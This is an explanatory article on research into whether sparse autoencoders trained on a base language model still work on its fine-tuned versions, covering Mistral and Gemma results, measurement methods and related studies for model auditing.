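# Taras Kutsyk on reusing sparse autoencoders to audit fine-tuned language models

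## The question Kutsyk's post asked, and what reuse would save

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs to work out what a model is representing as it processes text. Each SAE is fitted to one model, but developers often fine-tune their models, meaning they train them further. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024), Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea asked whether an SAE still works after fine-tuning. An SAE for Mistral-7B worked almost as well on a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems, but an SAE for Gemma-2b failed on a version fine-tuned on Python code.

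Taras Kutsyk was a master's student at the University of L'Aquila and a winter 2024 scholar in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The study began as a project for a three-month course run in the summer of 2024 by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety education organisation. It was posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 September 2024, according to the forum's index, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. It then went to UniReps, a workshop on neural representations at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The workshop met in Vancouver on 14 December, according to PMLR's *Proceedings of UniReps*. UniReps lists the study on its Blogpost Track blog, and co-author Tommaso Mencattini's CV also describes the accepted work as a blog post, so the forum text is the one to read.

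### Base models, fine-tuned models and SAEs

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Fine-tuning continues training on narrower data, such as code, mathematics or conversations. A chat model is a fine-tuned model that has learned to follow instructions and converse; developers often put "Instruct" in its name. Fine-tuning usually keeps the model's architecture and adjusts its numerical weights.

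Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. In Mistral-7B the vector has 4,096 entries. Individual entries reveal little, because a network can store more properties than the vector has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few of the properties are present in any one piece of text. For example, a direction that marks the inside of a Python loop isn't needed for a poem.

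An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It approximates the residual-stream vector x for a token as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a feature, a direction in the SAE's dictionary that ideally stands for one recognisable property of the input. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the token, and b is a fixed offset. The encoder computes these strengths as fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)ᵢ. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results.

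Training rewards the SAE for accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so a typical token activates only a handful of features out of tens of thousands. Researchers hope that a sparse description picks out the properties the model actually uses, but training doesn't guarantee this, and a person still has to read the texts that activate a feature to decide what it stands for.

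Reuse, or transfer, means taking an SAE trained on the activations of one model, the source model, and applying it without retraining to a fine-tuned descendant of that model. Training fitted both W_enc and the directions dᵢ to the source model's activations. If fine-tuning changes those activations, the encoder may miss features that are present or detect ones that are absent, and the decoder may reconstruct the wrong vector. But if the developer freezes every layer up to the point where the SAE is applied, the activations there cannot change, and the reconstruction is as good as before.

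### Why the authors wanted to know

Kutsyk and colleagues start from the fact that fine-tuned models far outnumber pretrained ones. Pretraining a competitive model takes so much computing power that few exist, and researchers could hope to build good SAEs for all of them. Fine-tuning takes much less, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had reached a million models by the time of the post. If each fine-tune needs its own SAE, most will never get one.

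The authors were also thinking about safety training. Earlier studies had found that a small amount of fine-tuning can erase a model's alignment, the good behaviour its developers trained into it. The authors therefore ask, "Is the interpretability of a model as weak as alignment to finetuning?" They argue that if interpretability is sturdier, examining a model's internals offers a path to safety that does not depend on fine-tuning alone.

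The authors would ultimately like to carry a safety argument over from a base model to its fine-tuned version. Suppose researchers had traced how the base model's features feed into one another and shown, for instance, that no feature for deception takes part in some important computation. With an SAE that transfers, they could repeat the analysis on the fine-tuned model and check whether the conclusion still holds. The authors call this the most ambitious meaning of transfer and leave it outside the post's scope, partly because no standard method for such an analysis existed.

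Fine-tuning might make a model unsafe without making it harder to interpret. For example, a short fine-tune might remove a model's refusals but barely change its activations, so the old SAE would still work. That would help someone auditing the model for hidden or unintended behaviour.

### The earlier result on chat models

The post follows a study that Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published about ten weeks earlier, in July 2024. For each of three base models, they trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model made from it, both at the same middle layer of the residual stream. They trained all the SAEs on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and then swapped the SAEs between each base model and its chat model.

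Three measures recur in this work. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Loss delta is the rise in a model's prediction error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Variance explained is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. It is negative when the SAE does worse than always predicting the average. The results for the chat model Mistral-7B Instruct follow.

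| SAE applied to Mistral-7B Instruct | L0 | Loss delta | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outlier tokens left out* | | | |
| Base SAE | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Chat SAE | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| *All tokens* | | | |
| Base SAE | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base SAE after retraining on 5 million tokens | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat SAE | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

With outliers excluded, the base SAE increased the chat model's prediction error only slightly more than the chat SAE did. Both increases were small compared with the gap between the model's error with its real activations (1.70) and with zeros in their place (10.37). The base SAE did worse on the other two measures, using about a quarter more features per token and still reproducing less of the variation in the activations.

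The measures can also give opposite rankings. On the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a much smaller model, the base SAE had a lower loss delta than the chat SAE, 0.24 against 0.43, but it explained less of the variance, 59.2% against 76.1%. An auditor who looked only at loss delta would have preferred the base SAE, despite its poorer reconstruction.

Chat models are not normally used on text like the Pile, so Kissane and colleagues also had Mistral-7B Instruct answer about 50 instructions and tested both SAEs on the answers. The base SAE again performed nearly as well as the chat SAE, with a loss delta of 0.33 against 0.30 and 49.7% of the variance explained against 54.4%. Both SAEs explained less of the variance on the answers than on the Pile. Part of the difficulty with chat data therefore comes from the SAEs' training data, and it also affects a chat SAE trained on the Pile.

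The lower half of the table shows where the base SAE failed. Fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly newlines and the marker that opens a text, produce extremely large activations, and the base SAE reconstructs the chat model's versions of them very badly. To fix this, the team trained the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. The retrained SAE came close to the chat SAE on loss delta and variance explained, with fewer active features, although the chat SAE was trained on 800 million tokens. This was a first attempt with untuned settings, and the team did not check whether the retrained features were as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch, which matters more for an audit than reconstruction does.

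Kissane and colleagues took the Mistral and Qwen results as a sign that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Feature Drift* (2026), that the base model's features remain relevant to the chat model but some start to activate on different inputs. If so, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature still means what it meant in the base model.

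### What reuse would save

For a rough estimate based on the Mistral figures, suppose an auditor wants an SAE at one layer of each of 100 fine-tunes of the same base model, and that training and repairing an SAE take as many tokens as they did for Kissane and colleagues. Training all 100 from scratch would take 100 × 800 million, or 80 billion tokens. Training one base SAE would take 0.8 billion, and repairing it for each fine-tune would add 100 × 5 million, or 0.5 billion. The total of 1.3 billion is about a sixtieth of the tokens needed to train from scratch. If the base SAE needs no repair, the total is 0.8 billion.

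Often someone else has already trained the first SAE. Kutsyk and colleagues had no time to train any during their course, so they took both of theirs from SAELens, a public library. An auditor who can do the same saves tokens from the first fine-tuned model onward, because repairing an SAE takes 5 million tokens and training a new one takes 800 million, 160 times as many.

Token counts are a crude measure of the work involved in training an SAE. They don't account for the size of the SAE's dictionary or the size of the model, which has to process every token to produce the activations. They also don't reflect batch size. Kissane and colleagues used batches of 256 for the repair and 4,096 for the original training, so the repair used 160 times fewer tokens but only about ten times fewer updates to the SAE's weights, roughly 20,000 compared with 195,000. An auditor who wants to cover several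 layers must multiply all these figures by the number of layers.

The largest omission from the figure of 5 million tokens is probably the work of interpreting features. A new SAE has a new dictionary, and a person or an automated system has to work out what its tens of thousands of features stand for. A reused SAE keeps its old directions, so the existing labels are at least a starting point. Retraining shifts the directions and puts some of those labels in doubt, and the figure also excludes the work of checking them again.

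Researchers have since found other ways to save compute. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) started training a larger model's SAE from weights carried over from a smaller model, which cut the compute for that training by about 50%. The gain is far smaller than Kissane and colleagues' 160 to 1, as one might expect between models that do not share weights. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) left the SAE unchanged and fine-tuned the language model around it by training a small set of added weights. This reduces the damage the SAE does to the model's predictions, but it suits an audit poorly because the auditor would be examining a slightly different model from the one in question.

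The estimate for 100 fine-tunes also assumes that SAEs which do not transfer can recover their performance through fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Kutsyk and colleagues make this claim and cite Kissane and colleagues for it, but neither team tested it. Kissane and colleagues repaired only the SAEs for Mistral and Qwen, which already worked on the chat models apart from the outlier tokens. The SAE that did not transfer was the one for Gemma-2b, whose chat version has weights unusually far from those of the base model. This base SAE raised the chat model's prediction error by 6.99, compared with 0.06 for the chat SAE, and the team did not try to repair it.

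The figure of 5 million tokens applies to SAEs that were nearly sound to begin with. A badly broken one might recover as quickly, or might need so much retraining that starting again would take no more tokens. If 10 of the 100 fine-tunes in the illustration turned out like Gemma-2b and needed new SAEs, the total would rise from 1.3 billion tokens to 9.3 billion, because training a new SAE takes 800 million tokens, 160 times as many as a successful repair.

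## Testing a base-model SAE on a fine-tuned model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues ran the same text through a base model and its fine-tuned version, applied the same SAE to both, and compared the results. The test involves no training, and an auditor can repeat it in four steps: compare the models' activations, set aside tokens with abnormally large activations, measure the SAE as a whole, and examine individual features.

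### The two cases and the baseline

The Mistral SAE applies to layer 8 of Mistral-7B and has 65,536 features. Its fine-tuned model is MetaMath-Mistral-7B, whose developers trained it on mathematics problems. The Gemma SAE applies to layer 6 of Gemma-2b and has 16,384 features. Dishank Shah made its fine-tuned model by training Gemma-2b's chat version on Python code, so two rounds of fine-tuning separate it from the base model. None of the developers froze any layers.

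The extra round of fine-tuning makes the Gemma result harder to interpret. Kissane and colleagues had already found that a base SAE fails on Gemma-2b's chat version, so the Python training may have caused little of the failure. Running the same test on the chat version would have shown how much each round contributed. An auditor whose model has gone through several rounds of fine-tuning can test the intermediate versions too, if they are available.

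For each case, the authors used 256,000 tokens from the SAE's training data. For the Gemma SAE, this is FineWeb, a collection of web text, according to the SAE's Neuronpedia catalogue page, *6-RES-JB*. Because the SAE was trained on this kind of text, any drop in performance comes from the change of model.

The authors first measured each SAE on its base model, which gives a baseline and a chance to catch mistakes. The release notes for the Gemma SAE, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, list an L0 of 53 and a prediction loss that rises from 2.647 to 3.103 with the SAE in place. The authors measured similar values, an L0 of 53.59 and a rise from 2.65 to 3.16. An auditor should make the same comparison, because a loading error can look like a failure to transfer. For example, the user must multiply activations by a constant before passing them to the layer-12 SAE in the same release, but not to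 the layer-6 SAE.

### Step 1: Compare the two models' activations

The first measurement does not involve the SAE. For each token, the auditor takes the residual-stream vector x from the base model and the vector y from the fine-tuned model, both at the SAE's layer, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

This activation cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.965 over all tokens for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma, or angles of about 15° and 48°. If x and y have the same length, the distance between them is √(2 − 2cos) times that length, which is about a quarter of the length for Mistral and four-fifths for Gemma. The Gemma SAE was therefore receiving vectors far from those it was trained on.

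Mistral's cosines clustered near 1, while Gemma's varied widely from token to token, a difference the averages don't show. In both cases the first token of a text had a cosine near 1, and the similarity settled at its usual level within a few tokens. Very short test texts would therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so Kutsyk and coauthors also measured the straight-line distance between the base and fine-tuned models' vectors. Gemma's distances were spread around a mean of about 120, while most of Mistral's were low. Typical vector lengths differ between models, so an auditor comparing several models should divide each distance by the length of the base model's vector.

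Kutsyk and his coauthors suggest using this step to choose among the thousands of fine-tunes on Hugging Face, but they call the link between similar activations and successful transfer an unproven heuristic.

### Step 2: Set aside the outlier tokens

Outlier tokens, which had also caused problems for Kissane and colleagues, made the loss and the variance explained unstable. For these two measures only, Kutsyk and colleagues removed activation vectors with a norm above 200 for Mistral (0.7% of tokens) and above 290 for Gemma (0.24%).

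Kissane and colleagues had used similar thresholds and recorded which tokens exceeded them. In Gemma-2b, base and chat versions alike, every outlier was the marker that opens a text. The Mistral outliers were more varied:

| Share of outliers | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a text | 63% | 53% |
| Newlines | 26% | 46% |
| Paragraph symbols | 11% | – |

In a sample of 100,000 tokens, these shares are about 49 outlier newlines in the base model and 101 in the chat model. Fine-tuning can change which tokens are outliers, so an auditor should list them separately for each model. This breakdown is only a rough guide to the MetaMath case, because Kissane and colleagues worked at layer 16 and found a smaller share of outliers, about 0.2%.

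Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that these large activations stay nearly the same whatever the input and act like constants in the model's calculations. When the team set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual values instead left accuracy unchanged. Later tokens also attend heavily to the tokens that carry these activations, so a bad reconstruction at one newline can disrupt how the model processes the text after it.

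An SAE can pass the filtered test and still fail on these tokens, which an audit may depend on. Newlines separate the statements in a Python program and often the steps in a mathematical solution. They can also come just before a chat model's answer. When Galichin and colleagues studied how chat models refuse harmful requests, they took activations from the last token before the response, which was a newline for the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) similarly describes the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation as places where chat-specific behaviour often concentrates.

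An auditor should therefore report the results with and without the filter and list the tokens it removed. If the audit depends on those tokens, the auditor can try briefly retraining the SAE, as Kissane and colleagues did to repair their Mistral SAE.

### Step 3: Measure the SAE as a whole

The next step is to measure how well the SAE reconstructs each model's activations and how many features it uses. A feature is dead if it never activates on the sample of text.

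| | Mistral-7B | MetaMath | Gemma-2b | Python fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without the SAE | 1.78 | 1.94 | 2.65 | 3.29 |
| Loss with the SAE | 1.93 | 2.10 | 3.16 | 7.50 |
| Loss delta | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Variance explained | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| L0 | 83.37 | 90.22 | 53.59 | 84.74 |
| L0 as a share of all features | 0.13% | 0.14% | 0.33% | 0.52% |
| Dead features | 0.76% | 0.64% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

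A model's prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so a loss delta of δ divides the typical probability of the right token by e^δ. For MetaMath, this factor is about 1.2, almost the same as for the base model. For the Python fine-tune, it is 67, and the typical probability drops from about 3.7% to 0.06%.

The auditor should compare loss deltas rather than the losses themselves, because the SAE doesn't cause all of a fine-tuned model's extra loss. The first row of the table shows that even without an SAE, both fine-tuned models predict this general text worse than their base models do.

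Many papers report the share of loss recovered instead. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the usual formula, (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the normal loss, H* is the loss with the SAE, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Using zeros raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE gets a respectable score. Judging by the release notes for the Gemma SAE, H₀ is about 12.4. With that value, the SAE would score about 54% on the Python fine-tune, which suggests partial success even though the model's predictions have collapsed.

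**Variance explained.** With x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction of an activation x, and μ for the average activation, variance explained is

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − μ‖²)

The Python fine-tune's −10.27 means that the SAE's squared error is 11.27 times the variance of the activations. Using the average activation for every token would give a much better reconstruction.

For MetaMath, the post's text describes a slight increase in variance explained, but its table shows a fall from 0.68 to 0.58. The unexplained variance grew by almost a third, from 0.32 to 0.42, while the loss delta hardly changed. The information the SAE lost evidently mattered little for predicting this text. It could still matter to an auditor, who may be looking for something that rarely affects the next word of an ordinary document.

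A high explained variance can mislead too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the direction along which activations vary most from all the others, which it calls content. Its SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the content variance unexplained, because the dominant direction accounted for nearly all the variance and was easy to reconstruct. A similar effect may explain the Gemma SAE's 0.97 on its base model, where the loss delta was more than three times Mistral's, although the largest activations had already been removed. It is therefore safer to compare an SAE's score with its own baseline than with another SAE's score.

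**L0** is the average number of features an SAE activates on a token. The post's rule of thumb is that a healthy SAE usually activates less than 1% of its features. For the Gemma SAE, 1% is 164 features, and it activated about 85 (0.52%) on the Python fine-tune. It passes easily even though its reconstruction is terrible. Kissane and colleagues' Gemma SAE also passes on the chat model, with 219 of 32,768 features active (0.67%). A low L0 doesn't rule out a failed transfer, because an SAE can activate a small number of the wrong features. The change in L0 from the baseline is more informative, and it was a 58% rise for Gemma and an 8% rise for Mistral.

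**Dead features.** The drop in dead features from 48.1% to 0.1% is a warning here, although fewer dead features would normally be good. During training, an SAE can leave a feature pointing in a direction that none of the base model's activations share, so the feature never activates on that model. If thousands of these features activate on the fine-tuned model, its activations have moved into regions that the base model's never reached.

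This warning was easy to see because the Gemma SAE already had so many dead features. According to its release notes, they were caused by a learning rate ten times the usual one, which the developer was testing to speed up training. The layer-12 SAE from the same release has fewer than 200 dead features, so it could not have shown such a large change.

Kutsyk and his coauthors also compared each feature's density, the fraction of tokens on which it activates, in the two models. They found a correlation between the log densities of 0.94 for Mistral and 0.47 for Gemma. They then plotted the strength of nonzero feature activations on 128,000 tokens. On a logarithmic scale, both Mistral models gave the usual bell-shaped curve, but the Python fine-tune gave a curve with three peaks, which they could not explain.

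### Step 4: Check individual features

An audit relies on individual features, and the averages in step 3 can conceal large differences between them. Kutsyk and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 regular features from each SAE, defined as those that activate on between one token in 100,000 and one in ten. For each feature, they recorded its strength on every token in the base model and the fine-tuned model, then computed the correlation between the two sets of values. This correlation is the feature activation similarity. It is 1 when the feature's strength follows the same pattern across tokens in both models, even if every value is halved in the fine-tuned model. An auditor who uses a fixed threshold to decide whether a feature is present should therefore compare the strengths as well.

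The mean was 0.958 for Mistral, with most features between 0.9 and 1. For Gemma it was 0.39, but about 10% of the features scored above 0.8. The authors suggest that any of these features that were interpretable in the base model would probably remain so, but add that the result could be noise.

The lower limit on density may add noise. In a sample of 256,000 tokens, a feature needs only three activations to count as regular, so a single strong activation shared by both models can produce a high correlation. An auditor could check for this by excluding features with fewer than, say, 100 activations and seeing whether the 10% figure changes.

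Correlation doesn't work for a feature that is dead in one of the two models, because its activation strengths in that model are all zero. For these features, the authors instead calculated what they call activation error. They added 10⁻¹⁰ to every strength, took base-10 logarithms, and averaged the absolute difference between the models over all tokens. For features dead only in the base model, the mean error was 0.025 for Gemma and 0.0003 for Mistral. The authors concluded that these features activate very weakly in the fine-tuned model and that a little retraining of the SAE could easily correct them.

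However, activation error mostly measures how often a feature activates. A token on which the feature is inactive in both models adds 0 to the average. If the feature is inactive in one model and has strength 1 in the other, the difference is 10, and a strength of 0.01 still gives 8. An error of 0.025 therefore means the average revived Gemma feature was active on roughly 0.3% of tokens. Nearly 7,900 features revived, so if the sample of 100 is typical, they made up 20 to 25 of the 85 features active on an average token. An auditor reading the list of active features would find them mixed in with the others.

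The largest strength observed among the 100 features was 1.1. This is better evidence that they are weak, but how weak depends on the usual strength of the other features.

Only two Gemma features in the sample did the opposite and died in the fine-tuned model, with errors of 0.34 and 3.19. By the same calculation, the second was active on about a third of all tokens in the base model. Features that common rarely have a clear meaning, so losing it may not matter much. In Mistral, the features that died had hardly been active in the base model.

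**The logit-similarity correction.** The authors also tried to check whether features have the same effect in both models. At its last step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix W to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Multiplying a feature's direction dᵢ by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature directly makes more or less likely. Logit similarity is the correlation between the results for the two models:

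corr(W_base dᵢ, W_fine-tuned dᵢ)

The mean logit similarity was 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.952 for Gemma. Kutsyk and coauthors first took the Gemma figure as a sign that the features which seemed to survive also kept their effects, but they soon added a correction to the post. Because there is only one SAE, both sides of the formula contain the same dᵢ, and only the output matrix can differ. The high score therefore mainly shows that fine-tuning barely changed that matrix. The fine-tuned model's activations do not enter the calculation, so a feature could have lost all meaning in the Python fine-tune and still have a high logit similarity.

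The correction also limits what the 10% of Gemma features with high scores can show. Feature activation similarity depends on the encoder, the part of the SAE that detects features. A high score means the encoder still responds to the same tokens, but the feature's effect on the model depends on the decoder direction dᵢ. Fine-tuning may have moved the property to a different direction that the encoder still partly picks up. Kutsyk and coauthors conclude that when the reconstruction is as poor as Gemma's, nobody can tell which features moved.

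An auditor can leave logit similarity out of the test. It would be more informative to change the fine-tuned model's activations along dᵢ and observe what the model does. Galichin and colleagues used this kind of intervention to study refusal.

### What the authors left untested

Kutsyk and colleagues tested two fine-tunes that differ in base model, size, SAE, training task and number of fine-tuning rounds, so it is unclear which difference determined the outcome. They would have preferred to fine-tune models themselves and track how the measures change during training. They tested only the residual stream at one layer of each model. Both fine-tuned models kept their base model's vocabulary apart from one padding token, so the results may not apply to a model whose developers added tokens for a new language.

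The choice of text probably matters most to an auditor. Kutsyk and colleagues used the SAEs' original training data, but people use fine-tuned models for mathematics, code or conversation. Galichin and colleagues later tested base SAEs on six pairs of base and chat models, at three depths each, and measured the effects of the text and the model separately. Switching from pretraining text to chat text while keeping the base model raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. But neither change caused much loss in the Qwen models.

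A test on pretraining text would have missed the larger of these two losses, so an auditor should also run the four steps on text from the fine-tuned model's tasks. The auditor should measure the base model on the same text to separate the effect of the text from the effect of fine-tuning.

Kutsyk and coauthors did not read the texts that activate individual features, because their course deadline left no time. Their evidence that a feature keeps its meaning is therefore entirely statistical, even for Mistral. An auditor who plans to rely on a particular feature should read the passages that activate it most strongly in the fine-tuned model and check that its old label still fits.

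## When a similarity check can be trusted

Besides using the activation cosine, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* suggests predicting whether an SAE will transfer by measuring how much fine-tuning changed the model's weights. The authors report that both checks "anecdotally correlate" with their results.

Kissane and colleagues tested three pairs of models, and Kutsyk and colleagues tested two. Two of the five tests failed, one with the chat version of Gemma v1 2B and the other with a Python fine-tune descended from it, so the heuristic is based on a single unusual model.

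### Why Gemma v1 2B failed

Tom Lieberum, first author of the paper on the Gemma Scope SAEs, found the unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma v1 2B and those of its chat version. Kissane and colleagues published the comparison and attributed the failure to this difference. Their explanation is plausible, but a single case can't show how much the weights can change before an SAE stops working. The problem also doesn't affect every Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that base SAEs transfer on the 2B and 9B models of Gemma 2, the next generation.

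A simple measure of weight change is

‖W_fine-tuned − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It needs no text and no run of either model, so it suits a search through thousands of fine-tunes. But changes in layers after the SAE cannot affect the activations the SAE receives, so the comparison should stop at the SAE's layer. Even then, the measure counts a change that ordinary text rarely brings into play as heavily as one that affects every token. The only weight figure that Kutsyk and colleagues give for their own models is a ratio of 1.117 between the norms of the two Gemma output matrices. That ratio compares sizes, and two unrelated matrices of equal size would score a perfect 1.

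In the comments under the post, Roger Dearnaley, a self-described ex-Googler, guessed at the cause. Google may have made Gemma 2B by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The base model and the Python model might then be separate students of two similar teachers. Dearnaley reasoned that two students with nothing in common at the start would have a cosine near 0, so a value of 0.669 would mean that they started from similar models or at least shared their token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

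The authors replied that the Python model is a fine-tune of the chat model, probably with few training steps, and that SAEs already fail on the chat model. This means the Python model was not distilled separately, but the base and chat models could still have had different teachers. Neither side had evidence about how Google trained them.

Dearnaley found the Mistral result unsurprising because, in a space of so many dimensions, a cosine of 0.96 means "almost identical". This judgment compares 0.96 with the cosine expected by chance. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* explains that independent random directions in n dimensions are nearly at right angles, and that their cosine has a variance of about 1/n. For Mistral's 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Both 0.96 and Gemma's 0.669 are far above chance, yet the Gemma SAE failed, so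 a cosine far above chance is not enough to show that an SAE can be reused.

Another commenter linked to a list of alternatives to cosine similarity, posted under the same article. It includes DIEM, a rescaled straight-line distance, and TS-SS, which combines angle and length. The list's author said they did not know whether any of them would do better, and Kutsyk replied that the team would look at them when it extended the work to more models. All of these measures would still reduce two whole vectors to one number. An SAE breaks each vector into many parts, and some of those parts can change a lot even when the vector as a whole hardly changes.

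### Low similarity without failure

Galichin and colleagues also used their six pairs of base and chat models to test the link between similarity and transfer. The base models were Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. They trained SAEs on each base model at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth, using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. Each SAE has 65,536 features and activates exactly 100 of them on each token.

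These base SAEs explained about 7 to 8 points less variance on chat models with chat text than on base models with ordinary text. The team also trained SAEs directly on the chat models with chat data, and these did about 9 points better than the base SAEs. The chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, so the gap might have been wider with equal training.

The team then looked for tokens on which the two models disagree. They ran 10 million tokens of pretraining text through each pair and kept those with an activation cosine below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late ones (medians across the six models). If transfer depended on similar activations, the SAEs should have done badly here. The team checked with what they call the explained ratio:

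‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

averaged over the selected tokens. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's vector than the base model's own vector is. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAEs captured something specific to the chat model.

This is a fairly lenient test. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 0.2 times their squared length, so a ratio of 0.5 leaves an error of 10% of the squared length. At a cosine of 0.6, the vectors are farther apart and the same ratio leaves an error of 40%, which most people would call a poor reconstruction. The paper doesn't break the ratio down by cosine, so its results apply most safely to tokens with cosines not far below 0.9.

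The SAEs produced these reconstructions with different features. For each token, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. This share ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a share of 0.1 means that about 18 are common to both, and 0.5 means about 67. This is part of the team's evidence for feature drift. The team did not report the share for tokens with a high cosine similarity, so it is unclear how much of the difference is specific to the tokens they selected.

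A low cosine on a sixth of the tokens is also a much milder condition than Gemma v1's average of 0.669 over all tokens. These results suggest that a fine-tune shouldn't be rejected just because some of its tokens look dissimilar, but they don't show that an SAE could still work on a model as far from its source as the Python fine-tune.

### High similarity with changed features

The opposite error is more dangerous for an audit, because a high cosine could persuade someone to skip the test. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already a chat model, separately on four tasks and tracked changes in its activations and features. The SAEs came from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection and were fitted to this same chat model. It is therefore the source model, and only one round of fine-tuning separates it from each descendant.

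The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. Chopra measured the activation cosine on held-out examples of the same task. Chopra also put the strengths of all 262,144 features on a token into one vector and took the cosine between the vectors from before and after fine-tuning. This is the feature cosine in the table, which gives both measures at the end of training.

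| Task | Measure | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Activation cosine | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| | Feature cosine | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | Activation cosine | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| | Feature cosine | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | Activation cosine | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| | Feature cosine | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | Activation cosine | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 |
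| | Feature cosine | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The activation cosine never fell below 0.960, close to the Mistral average that Dearnaley found reassuring, but the feature cosine fell to 0.557 on MultiNLI at layer 22. If all active features had the same strength, only about 56 of every 100 would be common to both models.

The activation cosine doesn't rank the fine-tunes in the same order as the feature cosine. At layer 22, tool calling has a slightly lower activation cosine than WildJailbreak (0.976 against 0.980) but a much higher feature cosine (0.873 against 0.707). The tool-calling figures are less certain than the rest because they come from only 13 test examples. Within a single training run, the two measures did move together. Between the 400th and 2,000th examples, each 0.01 drop in the activation cosine at layer 22 came with a drop of roughly 0.12 to 0.17 in the feature cosine. Someone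 fine-tuning a model could use the activation cosine to track drift, but it gives no fixed threshold that would be safe for other models.

**How both can be true.** Suppose that every activation at a layer contains the same large component m, plus a smaller part that depends on the text. Write the source model's vector as x = m + u and the fine-tuned model's as y = m + v, with u and v equally long and at right angles to m. Then

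cos(x, y) = (‖m‖² + u · v) / (‖m‖² + ‖u‖²)

If the common component m accounts for 90% of each vector's squared length, a cosine of 0.96 between the full vectors requires a cosine of only 0.6 between the remainders u and v. The SAE's fixed offset can reproduce m, so the features mostly describe the part that changed. Chopra did not measure the common component, and this is only one possible cause. An easy check is to subtract the source model's average activation from both vectors before taking the cosine.

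The SAE's threshold can also magnify small changes. In the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, a feature's strength is 0 until its input passes a learned threshold, then jumps to a positive value, so a slight change in the activation can switch the feature on or off. Large dictionaries may add to this if they contain several similar features, because a small shift can move activity from one to another. Chopra found the same pattern with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, so size alone doesn't explain it.

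Chopra interprets the low feature cosines as a rewriting of the model's meaning that doesn't show in the raw activations, but they might partly reflect this sensitivity of the encoder. To test this, one could add random noise to the source model's activations until their cosine with the originals is 0.96, then measure how far the feature cosine falls. Chopra didn't run this control or measure reconstruction, so the SAE may still reconstruct the MultiNLI model's activations well with a different set of features, as Galichin and colleagues' SAEs did. The study also covers only one small model.

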